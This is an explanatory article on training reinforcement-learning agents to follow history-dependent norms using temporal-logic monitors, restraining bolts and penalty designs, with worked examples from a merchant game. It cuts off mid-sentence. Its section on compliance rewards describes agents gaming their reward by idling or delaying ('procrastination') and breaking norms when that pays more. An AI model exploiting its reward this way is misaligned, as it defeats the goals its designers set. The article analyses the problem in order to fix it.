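# Training reinforcement-learning agents to obey norms that depend on history while keeping the state space manageable

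## Background: reinforcement learning, norms and rules about the past

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. After each action in its environment, the agent receives a number, called the reward, and it adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total reward. Engineers have applied the technique to robots, games and self-driving cars. But because the agent is trained only to maximise reward, it tends to learn to break a traffic rule, a contract or a custom when doing so earns the most reward. A small research field with links to machine ethics and legal informatics therefore studies how to train agents to obey norms, which are rules about what an agent ought to do, ought not to do or may do, and which the agent is able to break.

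Many norms concern the past. The duty to return borrowed things binds only people who have borrowed something. Someone who has received a warning may have to stay away from a place that remains open to everybody else. Such norms are history-dependent ("non-Markovian" in the technical literature) because an observer who sees only the present situation and action cannot tell whether anyone is breaking them. Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the present situation contains everything that matters. Adding a record of the past to the agent's description of its situation restores this assumption, but the number of distinct situations can then grow exponentially with the number of norms, and the agent has to learn what to do in each of them.

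### The Markov decision process

The usual mathematical model of the agent's problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, use a version with five parts:

- a set S of states, the situations in which the agent can find itself;
- a set A of actions;
- transition probabilities Pr(s, a, s′), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
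- a reward function R(s, a, s′), which attaches a number to each such transition;
- a labelling function L, which lists the basic facts that are true in each state.

In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, for example, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) train an agent to play a travelling merchant in a small computer game. The merchant crosses a grid, extracts wood from trees and ore from rocks, and sells the goods at a market on the far side. Bandits attack on certain squares, where the merchant can fight, try to escape, or appease them by unloading the goods. The state includes the merchant's square, the inventory, whether an attack is under way and whether the sun has set. The agent gets rewards for gathering resources and for unloading them at the market, and loses points for unloading them anywhere else.

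A policy π is a rule for choosing actions: for each state it fixes an action, or a probability for each action. The measure of a policy is the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G_t = R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) + γ R(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}, s_{t+2}) + γ² R(s_{t+2}, a_{t+2}, s_{t+3}) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a sale worth 100 points ten steps from now adds about 35 points to the present return. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onward. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. An optimal policy has the highest possible value in every state, and an agent that knows its Q-values can act optimally by choosing the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

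Q-learning, which Watkins and Dayan described in 1992, estimates these numbers without any model of the environment. The agent keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. Each time it takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in state s′, it corrects a single entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The bracket holds the gap between the old estimate and a fresh one, made up of the reward just received and the best estimate for the next state. The learning rate α sets how much of that gap the agent closes. A rate near 1 makes the table jump with every experience, and a small rate makes it average over many.

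The table does not record how the agent arrived in s. Leaving this out is safe only under the Markov assumption that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Whether this assumption holds depends more on how the state describes the world than on the world itself. A state that included the full history of the run would always satisfy it, but the agent would then almost never see the same state twice and would have too few repeat visits to average over.

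### Labels, traces and automata

Stating a rule about the past precisely requires a record of the past and a language for describing it. The record is called a trace, and it lists the labels that were true at each step of a run. For example, suppose a workshop has the labels *borrow*, *return* and *exit*. If the agent takes a tool, does some work, brings the tool back and leaves, the trace is {borrow}, { }, {return}, {exit}. In the merchant study, Neufeld and colleagues also included the agent's actions in the trace, because norms often require or forbid a particular action regardless of the state that results.

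The language is linear temporal logic on finite traces, LTLf for short. It descends from a logic for concurrent programs whose runs never end, and De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013), examined what changes when the run does end. Formulas combine labels with the ordinary "not", "and", "or" and "if … then", and with temporal operators:

| Operator | True at a step when | Example |
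|---|---|---|
| next, ◯φ | a following step exists and φ is true there | ◯ at_market: one step from now the merchant is at the market |
| until, φ U ψ | ψ is true now or later, and φ is true at every step before that | ¬sundown U at_market: the merchant reaches the market, with the sun up at every step before |
| eventually, ◇φ | φ is true now or at some later step | ◇ unload: the merchant unloads at some point |
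| always, □φ | φ is true now and at every step to the end | □ ¬at_danger: the merchant never enters a dangerous square |

"Eventually φ" is shorthand for "true until φ", and "always φ" for "not eventually not φ", so next and until are the only basic temporal operators needed. "φ until ψ" requires ψ to happen at some point, which makes it stricter than "until" in everyday English. A merchant who wanders in daylight forever therefore does not satisfy the formula in the table.

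On a finite trace, ◯φ is false at the last step for every φ, even one that is always true, because there is no next step. On an endless run, "always eventually φ" means that φ keeps recurring, but on a finite run it means only that φ is true at the last step. The conditional form □(borrow → ◇ return) is still useful on a finite run. It means that whenever the agent borrows, it returns something at that step or later, before the run ends.

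A formula describes whole traces, but a deterministic finite automaton reads a trace step by step, so an agent can use it in the middle of a run. The automaton consists of an alphabet of possible inputs (here, sets of labels), a finite set of states, an initial state, a set of final states, and a transition function that gives the next state for each state and input. It accepts a trace if it is in a final state after reading the whole trace. For every LTLf formula, there is an automaton that accepts exactly the traces on which the formula is true.

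For the workshop, three states are enough: *clear*, *owing* and *breached*. The automaton starts in *clear*. A *borrow* label moves it to *owing*, a *return* label moves it back, and an *exit* label in *owing* moves it to *breached*, the only final state. On the trace above, it passes through *owing*, *owing* and *clear*, and ends in *clear*. Without the *return* label, it would have ended in *breached*. An automaton that reads a trace to report violations is called a monitor. Its current state is its only memory, so even after a thousand steps it distinguishes only three kinds of past.

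### Kinds of norm

Norms differ from the safety constraints that engineers usually impose on learning agents. In Robohub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), an account for general readers, Ciabattoni and Neufeld give the example of a self-driving car that never collides with anything but behaves so oddly or rudely that human drivers react unsafely. A norm describes ideal behaviour, and actual behaviour may fall short of it, so any formal treatment has to represent violations and what follows them.

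An obligation O(α|β) makes α obligatory whenever condition β is true. A prohibition on α is an obligation of not-α. Legal theory distinguishes several senses of permission, but the work on reinforcement learning discussed here uses only one, an exception to a prohibition or an obligation. In the 2026 study, Neufeld and colleagues apply these concepts to the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects food pellets in a maze and can sometimes eat the ghosts. Their "vegan" norm forbids eating any ghost. Adding a permission to eat the blue ghost makes the player what they call a "vegetarian". In the merchant game, extracting wood is forbidden except when the merchant carries none, and the trained merchant extracts wood once and then stops.

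A contrary-to-duty obligation comes into force because the agent has violated another obligation. In the Robohub article's example, a driver must keep ten metres from the cars in front and behind, but if the car behind is closer than that, the driver should slow down and widen the gap ahead. The second rule never applies if everyone keeps the first, which is awkward for any method that searches only for flawless behaviour. Similarly, the merchant must stay out of dangerous squares, but if it is in one and under attack, it must unload the goods and not fight.

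Norms can also be divided by their timing. *Characterising Deadlines in Temporal Modal Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues, 2007) classifies how legal and commercial rules use deadlines, and the later work on learning agents takes its categories from this paper. A punctual obligation falls due at the same step its condition is true. The other two kinds have a trigger, which starts the duty, and a deadline. Under a maintenance obligation, the agent must keep something true from the trigger to the deadline, as when a bank requires a positive balance for thirty days after a customer opens an account. Under an achievement obligation, the agent must bring something about at least once before the deadline, as when a customer has thirty days to pay an invoice. The deadline releases the account holder, who could have broken the rule on any day before it, but puts a customer who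 has not paid the invoice in breach.

Obligations also differ in what happens after a missed deadline. An unpaid invoice stays due, but delivering a wedding cake serves no purpose after the wedding. A late payment may trigger a fine, which is a new obligation that needs its own deadline, and Governatori and colleagues describe the result as a cascade. Permissions can expire too, as when a buyer has thirty days to return goods.

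These kinds differ in how much an agent must remember:

- A punctual obligation or prohibition needs no memory, provided that the current state and action show both the condition and the conduct. Entering a dangerous square is a violation whatever came before.
- A permission needs as much memory as its condition does. The merchant's exception for wood needs none, because the inventory is part of the state.
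- Contrary-to-duty obligations go both ways. A driver can see the gap behind, and the merchant can see the bandits. A Pac-Man who must give up a turn after eating a ghost has to remember the meal for a step, unless the screen still shows it, and a duty to keep away after a warning may last for the rest of the run.
- Maintenance and achievement obligations normally need memory, since the trigger may lie far back. For a maintenance obligation the agent needs to know whether the duty is still running, and for an achievement obligation whether it is still unfulfilled.

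One bit is enough for these last two kinds when the deadline is an event that the agent can observe, such as sunset. A deadline of thirty days calls for a counter, unless the state happens to include the time elapsed since the trigger. The merchant's own achievement obligation is to visit the market before sunset after leaving home. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025), set it against the ban on dangerous squares on a map where the only road to the market crosses one. With the ban alone, their merchant circled near home until the run timed out. (MORL is multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which the agent pursues several rewards at once.)

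Whether a norm is history-dependent depends on both the norm and the state description. If the state lists what the agent is carrying and who owns it, "return what you borrowed" is an ordinary rule about the present. If the state omits this information, the agent needs some record of the past to follow the rule.

### Why an ordinary learner fails: the borrowed tool

Suppose an agent arrives at the exit of a workshop. In half of all runs it has borrowed a tool on the way, but the state at the exit looks the same either way. Leaving directly earns 10. Going back to the tool rack before leaving earns 8 because of the detour. Leaving with a borrowed tool incurs a penalty of 20, which brings the total for that run to −10. Rewards are not discounted.

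An agent that remembers whether it borrowed the tool makes the detour only if it borrowed it. Its reward is 8 when it makes the detour and 10 when it leaves directly, for an average of 9.

An agent without memory has to treat both situations alike. If it always makes the detour, it earns 8. If it always leaves directly, it earns 10 in half of the runs and −10 in the other half, which averages 0. Choosing at random does not help, because an agent that makes the detour with probability p earns 8p on average, which is at most 8.

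With a learning rate of 0.1 and an initial estimate of 0 for leaving directly, Q-learning raises the estimate to 1 after a run without the tool, then lowers it to −0.1 after a run with the tool. This estimate keeps fluctuating around 0 while the estimate for the detour settles at 8, so the agent ends up walking back to the rack every time, even though it has nothing to return in half of the cases. Longer training doesn't change this, and neither does replacing the table with a neural network, as long as the network receives the same input with and without the tool.

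In this version, with a penalty of 20 for leaving with the tool, the agent without memory obeys the norm but gives up more reward than necessary. If the penalty is c instead, leaving directly averages 10 − c/2, which beats the detour whenever c is below 4. At c = 3, the agent without memory always leaves directly, earns an average of 8.5, and breaks the norm in every run in which it borrowed the tool. The agent with memory returns the tool at any penalty above 2 and still averages 9. No value of c gives the agent without memory both compliance and an average of 9.

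Rare violations are even harder to prevent. Suppose the penalty is 20 again, but the agent borrows the tool in only one run out of twenty. Leaving directly now averages 9 and the detour 8, so the agent without memory never returns the tool. With memory, it would take the detour only when it had borrowed the tool, and would average 9.9.

### The problem as stated in 1996

The general form of this difficulty goes back to *Rewarding Behaviors*, a 1996 conference paper by Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove on planning under uncertainty. Its example is a robot that should earn a reward for delivering coffee only if somebody asked for it beforehand, perhaps within the last k steps. The robot's movements fit the Markov assumption well enough, since where it goes next depends on where it is. But the reward does not, because two deliveries that look identical may deserve different rewards.

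Bacchus and colleagues called such a problem a decision process with non-Markovian reward. Its reward function applies to whole histories ⟨s₀, …, s_n⟩ and not to single states. Since there are infinitely many histories, the function can't be written out as a list, so they specified it with a finite set of temporal formulas, each with a number attached. At every step the agent receives the sum of the numbers whose formulas are true of the history so far. The formulas refer only to the past, with operators such as "in the previous step", "once" and "since", because, they argued, an agent should be rewarded for what has actually happened. Such formulas can restrict the reward to the first delivery after a request, or give larger rewards for faster delivery. For example, if r₁, r₂ and r₃ are attached to delivery within one, two and three steps of the request, a robot that delivers in one step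 collects all three, while one that takes three steps collects only r₃. A negative number turns the reward into a penalty, though the paper deals with tasks and requests, not law or ethics.

The standard methods fail here for the same reason that Q-learning fails at the workshop exit. Dynamic programming, the family of algorithms that Bellman introduced in the 1950s, computes a state's value from the values of the states that can follow it. If the value also depends on how the agent reached the state, the state has no single value to compute. In principle, one can instead search among policies that map entire histories to actions, but with |S| states there can be up to |S|ⁿ histories of length n, so the search soon becomes intractable.

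Bacchus and colleagues developed an algorithm that adds the relevant part of the history to each state, producing an ordinary MDP with more states. The number of states depends on what the reward formula requires the agent to remember. For "G has been true at least once", a single bit is enough, however long the run. For "P was true exactly n steps ago", the agent has to remember whether P was true at each of the last n steps, because each of those steps will later be the one n steps back. The agent must therefore distinguish 2ⁿ possible histories, or about a million when n is 20.

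## Writing the norm as a test on histories

Bacchus and colleagues use formulas to describe requests and deliveries. To treat a norm the same way, an engineer has to turn its wording into a formula that is true of some histories and false of others. The formula can describe either obedience or breach, and the choice affects what the agent learns.

### From a sentence to a formula

Under the workshop rule, anyone who borrows a tool must return it before leaving. This is an achievement obligation, with borrowing as the trigger β, returning as the required conduct α and leaving as the deadline δ. A compliance specification is a formula that is true of exactly the traces that keep the norm. A violation specification is its negation, which becomes true when the agent breaks the norm. In their 2024 merchant study, Neufeld and colleagues gave both for each kind of obligation:

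| Obligation | Compliance specification | Violation specification | The agent breaks it if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punctual | □(β → α) | ◇(β ∧ ¬α) | at some step β is true and α is not |
| Maintenance | □(β → (δ R α)) | ◇(β ∧ (¬δ U ¬α)) | α fails at the trigger or later, and the deadline has not passed before that |
| Achievement | □(β → (α R ¬δ)) | ◇(β ∧ (¬α U δ)) | the deadline arrives and α has not happened since the trigger |

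R is the "release" operator. δ R α means that α stays true up to and including the first step at which δ is true, or to the end of the run if δ never becomes true.

With the workshop's labels, the violation specification is ◇(borrow ∧ (¬return U exit)), which means that at some point the agent borrows and then exits without first returning anything. The monitor with the states *clear*, *owing* and *breached* checks exactly this condition. The norm "Once warned, keep your distance until told otherwise" is a maintenance obligation with the violation specification ◇(warned ∧ (¬released U near)).

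The formulas also settle cases that the wording leaves open. An agent that comes near on the same step it is released still breaks the norm, and a merchant who reaches the market on the same step the sun sets is late. If the run ends before the deadline, an unfulfilled achievement obligation does not count as broken. The workshop formula does not count tools. An agent that borrows a hammer and a saw but returns only the hammer before leaving still satisfies it, because one *return* label follows both *borrow* labels. Preventing this requires a separate pair of labels and a separate formula for each tool.

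Norms can also contain terms that are not labels. In *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni gave an early version of the merchant a duty to be environmentally friendly. They linked this duty to the game through "counts as" rules, under which picking up wood counts as deforestation and deforestation counts as environmentally unfriendly. Their algorithm uses a theorem prover to check, for every possible combination of labels, whether a state with those labels violates the norms. It then writes a formula that excludes the combinations that do. The algorithm runs only once, before training, but the number of combinations doubles with each added label.

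Neufeld and colleagues give a short proof that no formula of this kind is itself an obligation, although a formula can still separate the traces that comply with a norm from those that violate it. Suppose some temporal formula meant "p is obligatory when q" and was true of exactly the traces that comply. Its negation would mean "p is not obligatory when q", which is a permission. Nobody can violate a permission, so every trace complies with it. A trace that complies with the obligation would then satisfy both the formula and its negation, which is impossible.

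### Why one formula loses a contrary-to-duty obligation

With several norms, the obvious step is to join their compliance specifications with "and". This fails for contrary-to-duty obligations. The standard example in the philosophical literature is "gentle murder": you ought not to kill, but if you kill, you ought to kill gently. For the merchant, the joint formula would be

□ ¬at_danger ∧ □((at_danger ∧ attack) → unload)

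If the merchant never enters a dangerous square, the second half of the formula is automatically true. If it does enter one, the first half is false, so the whole formula is false whatever the merchant does about the bandits. The joint formula is therefore equivalent to □ ¬at_danger, and an agent that learns only to make it true has no reason to unload once it is in danger. On the 2022 map, such an agent could not leave home without making the formula false, because every way out led through a dangerous square.

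Neufeld and colleagues also tried a weaker standard, which accepts a trace that breaks the main norm as long as it keeps the contrary-to-duty obligation. Under this standard, the gentle murderer has done nothing wrong. They proved that, apart from some special cases, it is now the main norm that has no effect. A merchant that may enter dangerous squares whenever it unloads there has no reason to avoid them, and the best route under this formula runs through both dangerous areas on the map. They picked out these routes by hand, without training an agent on the formulas.

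*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) suggested penalties graded by how much of a set of norms the agent has violated, and left open whether an agent could learn from them. Separate formulas with separate penalties produce such a grading. The 2024 study used a penalty of 5 for being in a dangerous square and 120 for failing to unload during an attack:

| On a given step, the merchant | Joint formula | Weaker standard | Separate penalties |
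|---|---|---|---|
| is outside the dangerous squares | can still be true | can still be true | 0 |
| is in danger and under attack, and unloads | false | can still be true | 5 |
| is in danger and under attack, and fights | false | false | 125 |

Only the last column distinguishes all three cases.

### The restraining bolt

Bacchus and colleagues had already assigned a numerical reward to each formula in 1996, but the 2024 study took the method from later work on safety, *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018). The name comes from a *Star Wars* device that limits what a droid can do. In the paper, a restraining bolt is a list of pairs (φᵢ, rᵢ), each containing a temporal formula and a reward, together with the labels that the formulas use. Whenever the monitor for φᵢ accepts the trace so far, the agent receives rᵢ in addition to its ordinary reward.

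The agent does not need to see the labels. In one example, a robot serves drinks and snacks at a party. It perceives its own position, the items and where people are, but it cannot recognise individuals or remember whom it has served. The bolt requires the robot to serve everyone exactly one drink and one snack, and no alcohol to minors. The bolt has its own sensors for identity, age and items received. The robot gets the bolt's rewards and the current state of each monitor as additional inputs. De Giacomo and colleagues proved that an agent can learn an optimal policy from these inputs and its own perceptions alone.

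In a simulation with two guests and four deliveries, the robot learned to follow the rule after about a minute. In the arcade game Breakout, the bolt required the player to clear the columns of bricks from left to right. An agent whose paddle could also shoot learned this within five minutes on a 4 × 6 wall, and an agent whose paddle could only move learned it within an hour on a 4 × 5 wall. The researchers chose time limits long enough for a compliant policy to appear, so the results don't show how reliably the method works. They also didn't guarantee that a trained agent will comply, since a bolt can require something impossible.

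All of these specifications describe tasks to complete. The training program ended each episode as soon as the formula became true, so the agent could gain nothing after that point.

### How a reward for compliance leads to idling

The norm □(β → α) is true from the first step until the agent breaks it, and it stays true if the condition β never arises. An agent that earns r whenever its trace satisfies the formula therefore earns r at every step until it breaks the norm, so a longer run without a violation earns more.

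Neufeld and colleagues worked through an example on a small map with one dangerous square, a rock, a tree and a market. The merchant gets 50 for each resource it extracts and 100 for each one it unloads at the market. The norm, written □(at_tree → ¬extract), forbids extracting wood, and complying with it earns r per step. They compared three policies, with the merchant starting in the dangerous square under attack.

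The merchant can comply. It fights its way out, extracts ore at step 2 and sells it at step 10:

V_comply = 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹)

It can also violate the norm by extracting wood on the way, at step 4, and selling both goods:

V_violate = 50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) − rγ⁴

Or it can idle, by trying again and again to escape from the bandits. Escape always fails in this game, and after 15 attempts the accumulated damage costs the merchant 50 points:

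V_idle = r(1 + γ + … + γ¹⁴) − 50γ¹⁵

For compliance to beat violation, the lost reward rγ⁴ must exceed the extra income 50γ⁴ + 100γ¹⁰. Dividing by γ⁴ gives

r > 50 + 100γ⁶

With γ = 0.9 the right-hand side is 50 + 53.14, so r must exceed 103.14.

For compliance to beat idling, the rewards for the first ten steps cancel out, and the condition is

50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + 50γ¹⁵ > r(γ¹⁰ + γ¹¹ + γ¹² + γ¹³ + γ¹⁴)

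With γ = 0.9, the left side is 40.50 + 34.87 + 10.29 = 85.66 and the bracket on the right is about 1.428, so r must stay below 59.99. No value of r satisfies both this and the requirement that r exceed 103.14. If γ were lowered to 0.8, any r between about 76 and 123 would make compliance better than both alternatives. But Neufeld and colleagues point out that an engineer may already have tuned γ for the agent's main task.

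The lower bound on r assumes that the merchant loses r only on the step when it extracts the wood, as in the formula for V_violate. Under the paper's definition of the bolt, however, an "always" formula that has become false stays false, so the violator would lose r on every step from the extraction to the market. The lower bound then drops to 103.14 / (1 + γ + … + γ⁵), or about 22.0, and any r between 22 and 60 makes compliance the best of the three policies.

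Even then, the merchant has a reason to wait if it can see how much damage it has taken, because it can delay the fight for a few steps and still finish the job. Each step of delay earns r and postpones everything in V_comply by one step, so delay increases the return whenever r > (1 − γ)V_comply. At γ = 0.9, this means any r above about 21.6. A reward large enough to deter the violation is again large enough to make the merchant delay the fight.

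The problem also appeared in practice when the agents that Neufeld and colleagues trained on compliance specifications prolonged their runs and got stuck in cycles. By 2026, Neufeld and colleagues were calling this "procrastination", and they criticized a 2024 deep-learning method by Xiao, Li and Wang for the same problem. That method rewards compliance with a single formula, so it also has trouble with contrary-to-duty obligations.

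De Giacomo and colleagues partly addressed this problem in the original bolt by allowing a label, *Done*, that is true only when the episode is over. A formula's reward can then be given once, at the end, so the agent gains nothing by waiting. But an agent that has broken an "always" norm once has already lost the reward, so it has no reason to obey the norm for the rest of the episode.

### Penalties for violations

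The normative restraining bolt of the 2024 study pairs each violation specification ψᵢ with a penalty rᵢ. On each step the agent receives

R(s, a) − (the sum of rᵢ over all monitors that reach a final state on that step)

The idea follows the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who in 1958 analysed "you ought to do α" as "if you don't do α, a sanction necessarily follows". An agent that breaks no norm gets only its ordinary reward, however long it takes.

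In the example above, the violation specification is ◇(at_tree ∧ extract). If the merchant pays r once for extracting the wood, the values become

V_comply = 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰

V_violate = 50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰ − rγ⁴

V_idle = −50γ¹⁵

The penalty must still exceed 103.14 to deter the violation. But at γ = 0.9, complying is worth 75.37 and idling is worth −10.29, whatever r is. The penalty no longer has an upper bound, so any value above 103.14 works.

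The formula ◇(at_tree ∧ extract) includes both a place and an action. Formulas in the 2022 version could refer only to states, so Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni had to describe extraction by its effect, as a step from a state with a tree to a state with cut wood. If wood already lay in the square next to a tree, walking from the tree to the wood would fit the same description, and the formula would forbid it. The 2024 version avoids this problem because its traces include actions.

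A permission enters the bolt as a reward that cancels a penalty. For the merchant's wood exception, the bolt contains two pairs:

- ◇(at_tree ∧ extract), with a penalty of 100;
- ◇(at_tree ∧ extract ∧ ¬has_wood), with a reward of 100.

A merchant without wood that cuts down a tree triggers both the penalty and the reward and ends up with 0, while a merchant with wood triggers only the penalty. The reward cannot become a goal in itself, because every step that earns it also incurs the penalty. This holds only if the reward and penalty are equal in size and the exception covers nothing beyond what the norm forbids.

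### Resetting the monitor after a violation

A formula that starts with "eventually" stays true once it has become true. Its monitor enters a final state and never leaves, so the agent would receive the penalty on every remaining step whatever it did, and would have no reason to obey the norm again.

Neufeld and colleagues therefore reset the monitor after each violation. For punctual and achievement obligations, the monitor returns to its initial state. For maintenance obligations, it returns to its state just before the violation, since the duty normally continues. In the 2025 version, they built this rule into the transition function of the agent's decision process. Resets also affect how much memory a monitor needs.

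Returning to the initial state is right for a punctual obligation, which concerns one step at a time. For an achievement obligation, it means that the duty lapses at the deadline. This works for the wedding cake, but an unpaid invoice is still owed after its deadline, so the engineer has to add a contrary-to-duty obligation that the missed deadline triggers.

For a maintenance obligation, returning the monitor to its previous state after a violation can cause errors. The monitor for the warning needs two states besides the final one: *free*, when no warning is in force, and *bound*, when one is. If the agent is already near when the warning comes, the monitor reads {warned, near} in *free*, reports a violation and returns to *free*. It has not recorded the warning, so the agent can stay near without further penalty. The opposite error occurs if the agent comes near at the step when it is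 released. The monitor then returns to *bound*, and the duty continues after its deadline.

| Labels at each step | Steps in breach of the norm | Penalties that the agent pays |
|---|---|---|
| {warned}, {near}, {near}, {released} | 2 | 2 |
| {warned, near}, {near}, {near}, {released} | 3 | 1 |
| {warned}, {near, released}, {near} | 1 | 2 |

The case in the middle row is not unusual, since people usually warn someone to keep away because that person is already too close. A different reset solves both problems for this monitor. After a violation, the monitor moves to the state it would have reached if the agent had kept its distance on that step. From *free*, the labels {warned} lead to *bound*, and from *bound*, the labels {released} lead to *free*. The penalties in all three rows then match the breaches, and the monitor needs no extra states.

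The 2024, 2025 and 2026 studies of normative restraining bolts by Neufeld and colleagues could not have exposed this flaw, because none of them tested a maintenance obligation.

### The travelling merchant in 2024

The merchant game tests whether an agent will give up income to obey a norm. The most profitable squares lie beyond dangerous ones, and the merchant may not turn back. Without norms, the merchant learned within 3,000 episodes to take the route with the most resources and to fight in the dangerous squares. Neufeld and colleagues then trained it for 5,000 episodes under each of three sets of norms:

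| Norms | Violation and exception formulas | Penalty or reward | What the merchant learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacifist": stay out of danger, but unload if attacked there | ◇ at_danger | −5 | It unloads in the first dangerous area, which it cannot avoid, and goes around the second |
| | ◇(at_danger ∧ attack ∧ ¬unload) | −120 | |
| "Environmentally friendly": extract no wood, unless you carry none | ◇(at_tree ∧ extract) | −100 | It extracts wood once |
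| | ◇(at_tree ∧ extract ∧ ¬has_wood) | +100 | |
| "Early": after leaving home, visit the market before sundown | ◇(at_home ∧ (¬at_market U sundown)) | −50 | It takes a shorter and less profitable route and arrives in time |

The pacifist merchant behaved in a way that neither joint formula could produce in 2022. For this test, the researchers forced the merchant to keep moving towards the market, so it had to cross the first dangerous area. It could choose whether to enter the second, and it stayed out of danger even though this meant giving up the additional resources there. According to Neufeld and colleagues, without the reset it would have entered the second area, because after the first violation it would have been penalised either way.

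The size of each penalty depends on what the merchant loses by obeying the norm, not on how important the norm is. Staying out of danger is the main duty, but the penalty for violating it is only 5 because the merchant loses little by taking a detour. Unloading means giving up the goods it has gathered, so the penalty for refusing has to outweigh that loss.

These results show that the method can work for each kind of norm in the table. They are weaker evidence that it works reliably, since the paper shows only one learned route for each set of norms, in one small game. Neufeld and colleagues also found the penalties by trial and error. An algorithm in their 2025 paper later calculated the smallest sufficient penalties for the pacifist merchant as 2.9 and 67.7.

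## Attaching a memory to the state and counting what it costs

To learn from penalties that depend on the past, the agent needs each monitor's current state as part of its own state. An optimal policy for this enlarged problem is also optimal for the original one, but the enlarged problem has more states, sometimes far more.

### Building the enlarged process

The studies of restraining bolts use a construction from Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2018), in *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards*:

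1. Compile each formula φᵢ into a monitor with transition function δᵢ, and shrink the monitor to the smallest automaton that accepts the same traces.
2. Run all N monitors beside the environment. An enlarged state is a list (q₁, …, q_N, s), which contains the current state of every monitor and the environment state s.
3. Let the agent learn on the enlarged states with any ordinary algorithm.

The actions stay the same. If action a leads from s to s′ with probability Pr(s, a, s′), the enlarged process has

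Pr′((q₁, …, q_N, s), a, (q₁′, …, q_N′, s′)) = Pr(s, a, s′) if qᵢ′ = δᵢ(qᵢ, L(s) ∪ {a}) for every i, and 0 otherwise.

The monitors add no randomness because each has exactly one next state for the labels and action it reads. The rewards and penalties are those of the restraining bolt.

In the workshop, a run in which the agent keeps the tool looks like this:

| Enlarged state | Action | Label | The monitor moves to | Reward |
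|---|---|---|---|---|
| (rack, *clear*) | take the tool | borrow | *owing* | 0 |
| (bench, *owing*) | walk to the exit | none | *owing* | 0 |
| (exit, *owing*) | leave | exit | *breached*, then back to *clear* | 10 − 20 = −10 |

The Q-table now has two entries for leaving directly. With a learning rate of 0.1 and initial estimates of 0, the entry for (exit, *clear*) rises to 1, then 1.9, and settles at 10, while the entry for (exit, *owing*) falls to −1, then −1.9, and settles at −10. The detour is worth 8 in either case, so the agent takes it only when it owes a tool.

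The agent still needs the monitors after training, because without them it cannot determine which row of the learned table applies. Bacchus and colleagues pointed out that the agent never needs an explicit policy over whole histories. It starts with the environment state and an empty history, then updates the memory after every step from what it observes.

### Why an optimal policy stays optimal

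Bacchus and colleagues defined in 1996 when an enlarged process is equivalent to the original one. The definition has three conditions:

- Every enlarged state contains one environment state, and every environment state has one enlarged version with an empty history, for the start of a run.
- If an action leads from s to s′ with probability p, then from every enlarged version of s it leads with the same probability to exactly one enlarged version of s′.
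- Matching runs earn the same reward at every step.

The construction meets the second condition because the monitors are deterministic. It meets the third because the monitor for φᵢ is in a final state exactly when φᵢ is true of the trace so far.

Every run of the original process therefore matches exactly one run of the enlarged process, with the same probability and the same rewards. This means that a policy for the enlarged process has the same value when the agent uses it on the original problem. Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2011) also set out this result in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*. An optimal policy for the enlarged process is also optimal for the original problem. The agent can follow any policy for the original problem on the enlarged process, even one that consults the entire history, and receive the same value. But the enlarged process is an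 ordinary MDP, and an ordinary MDP with discounting always has an optimal policy that uses only the current state, so no policy that consults the history can do better.

The theorem concerns reward, so it guarantees compliance only if the penalties are large enough to make compliance optimal. If the penalty for keeping the tool is 1, the optimal policy keeps it in both processes. The theorem also assumes that the labels are correct and that the environment itself is Markovian.

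In 2024, Neufeld and colleagues restated the theorem for monitors that also read the agent's actions. Their 2025 paper builds resets into the transitions, but it defines the enlarged process directly and does not compare it with a history-based original. The same argument still works, since a monitor with a reset is also deterministic. However, the enlarged process then matches the history-based problem in which the penalties are those the reset monitors assign. If a monitor miscounts, as it does when someone warns an agent that is already too close, the agent learns a policy that is optimal for the wrong penalties.

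### How large one monitor can get

Compiling a formula takes two stages, and each can increase the size exponentially. The first produces a nondeterministic automaton, which may have several possible next states for the same input. Each of its states is a set of parts of the formula that must still come true, so a formula with n parts can produce up to 2ⁿ states. The second stage makes the automaton deterministic by tracking all the states it could be in, which gives up to 2^(2ⁿ) states. For n = 5, the bounds are 32 and more than four billion.

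These are worst cases. Brafman and colleagues describe the automata as manageable in most cases, citing 2005 experiments by Tabakov and Vardi. An engineer can also minimize a deterministic automaton in time polynomial in its size, but this helps only if the automaton was small enough to build.

Monitors for the standard obligations have far fewer states than the bounds allow. A punctual obligation has a monitor with two states, and a maintenance or achievement obligation has one with three. The trigger, the required conduct and the deadline can each be a long combination of labels without adding a state, because the monitor only checks whether the combination is true on the current step.

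Deadlines measured in time need more states, and small differences in wording can greatly change how many. Suppose each step is one day and an agent must make a payment within thirty days of receiving an invoice. If any payment settles all earlier invoices, the monitor only needs to track the age of the oldest unpaid one. That takes 31 states, apart from the final state: one for "nothing owed" and one for each age from 0 to 29 days. If the agent must instead make a payment exactly thirty days after each invoice, the monitor has to record on which of the last thirty days an invoice arrived, which takes 2³⁰ states, or more than a billion. Bacchus and colleagues found the same growth for "P was true exactly n steps ago".

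### How several norms multiply

The other source of growth is the number of norms. If the environment has |S| states and the monitors have |Q₁|, …, |Q_N| states, the enlarged process has up to
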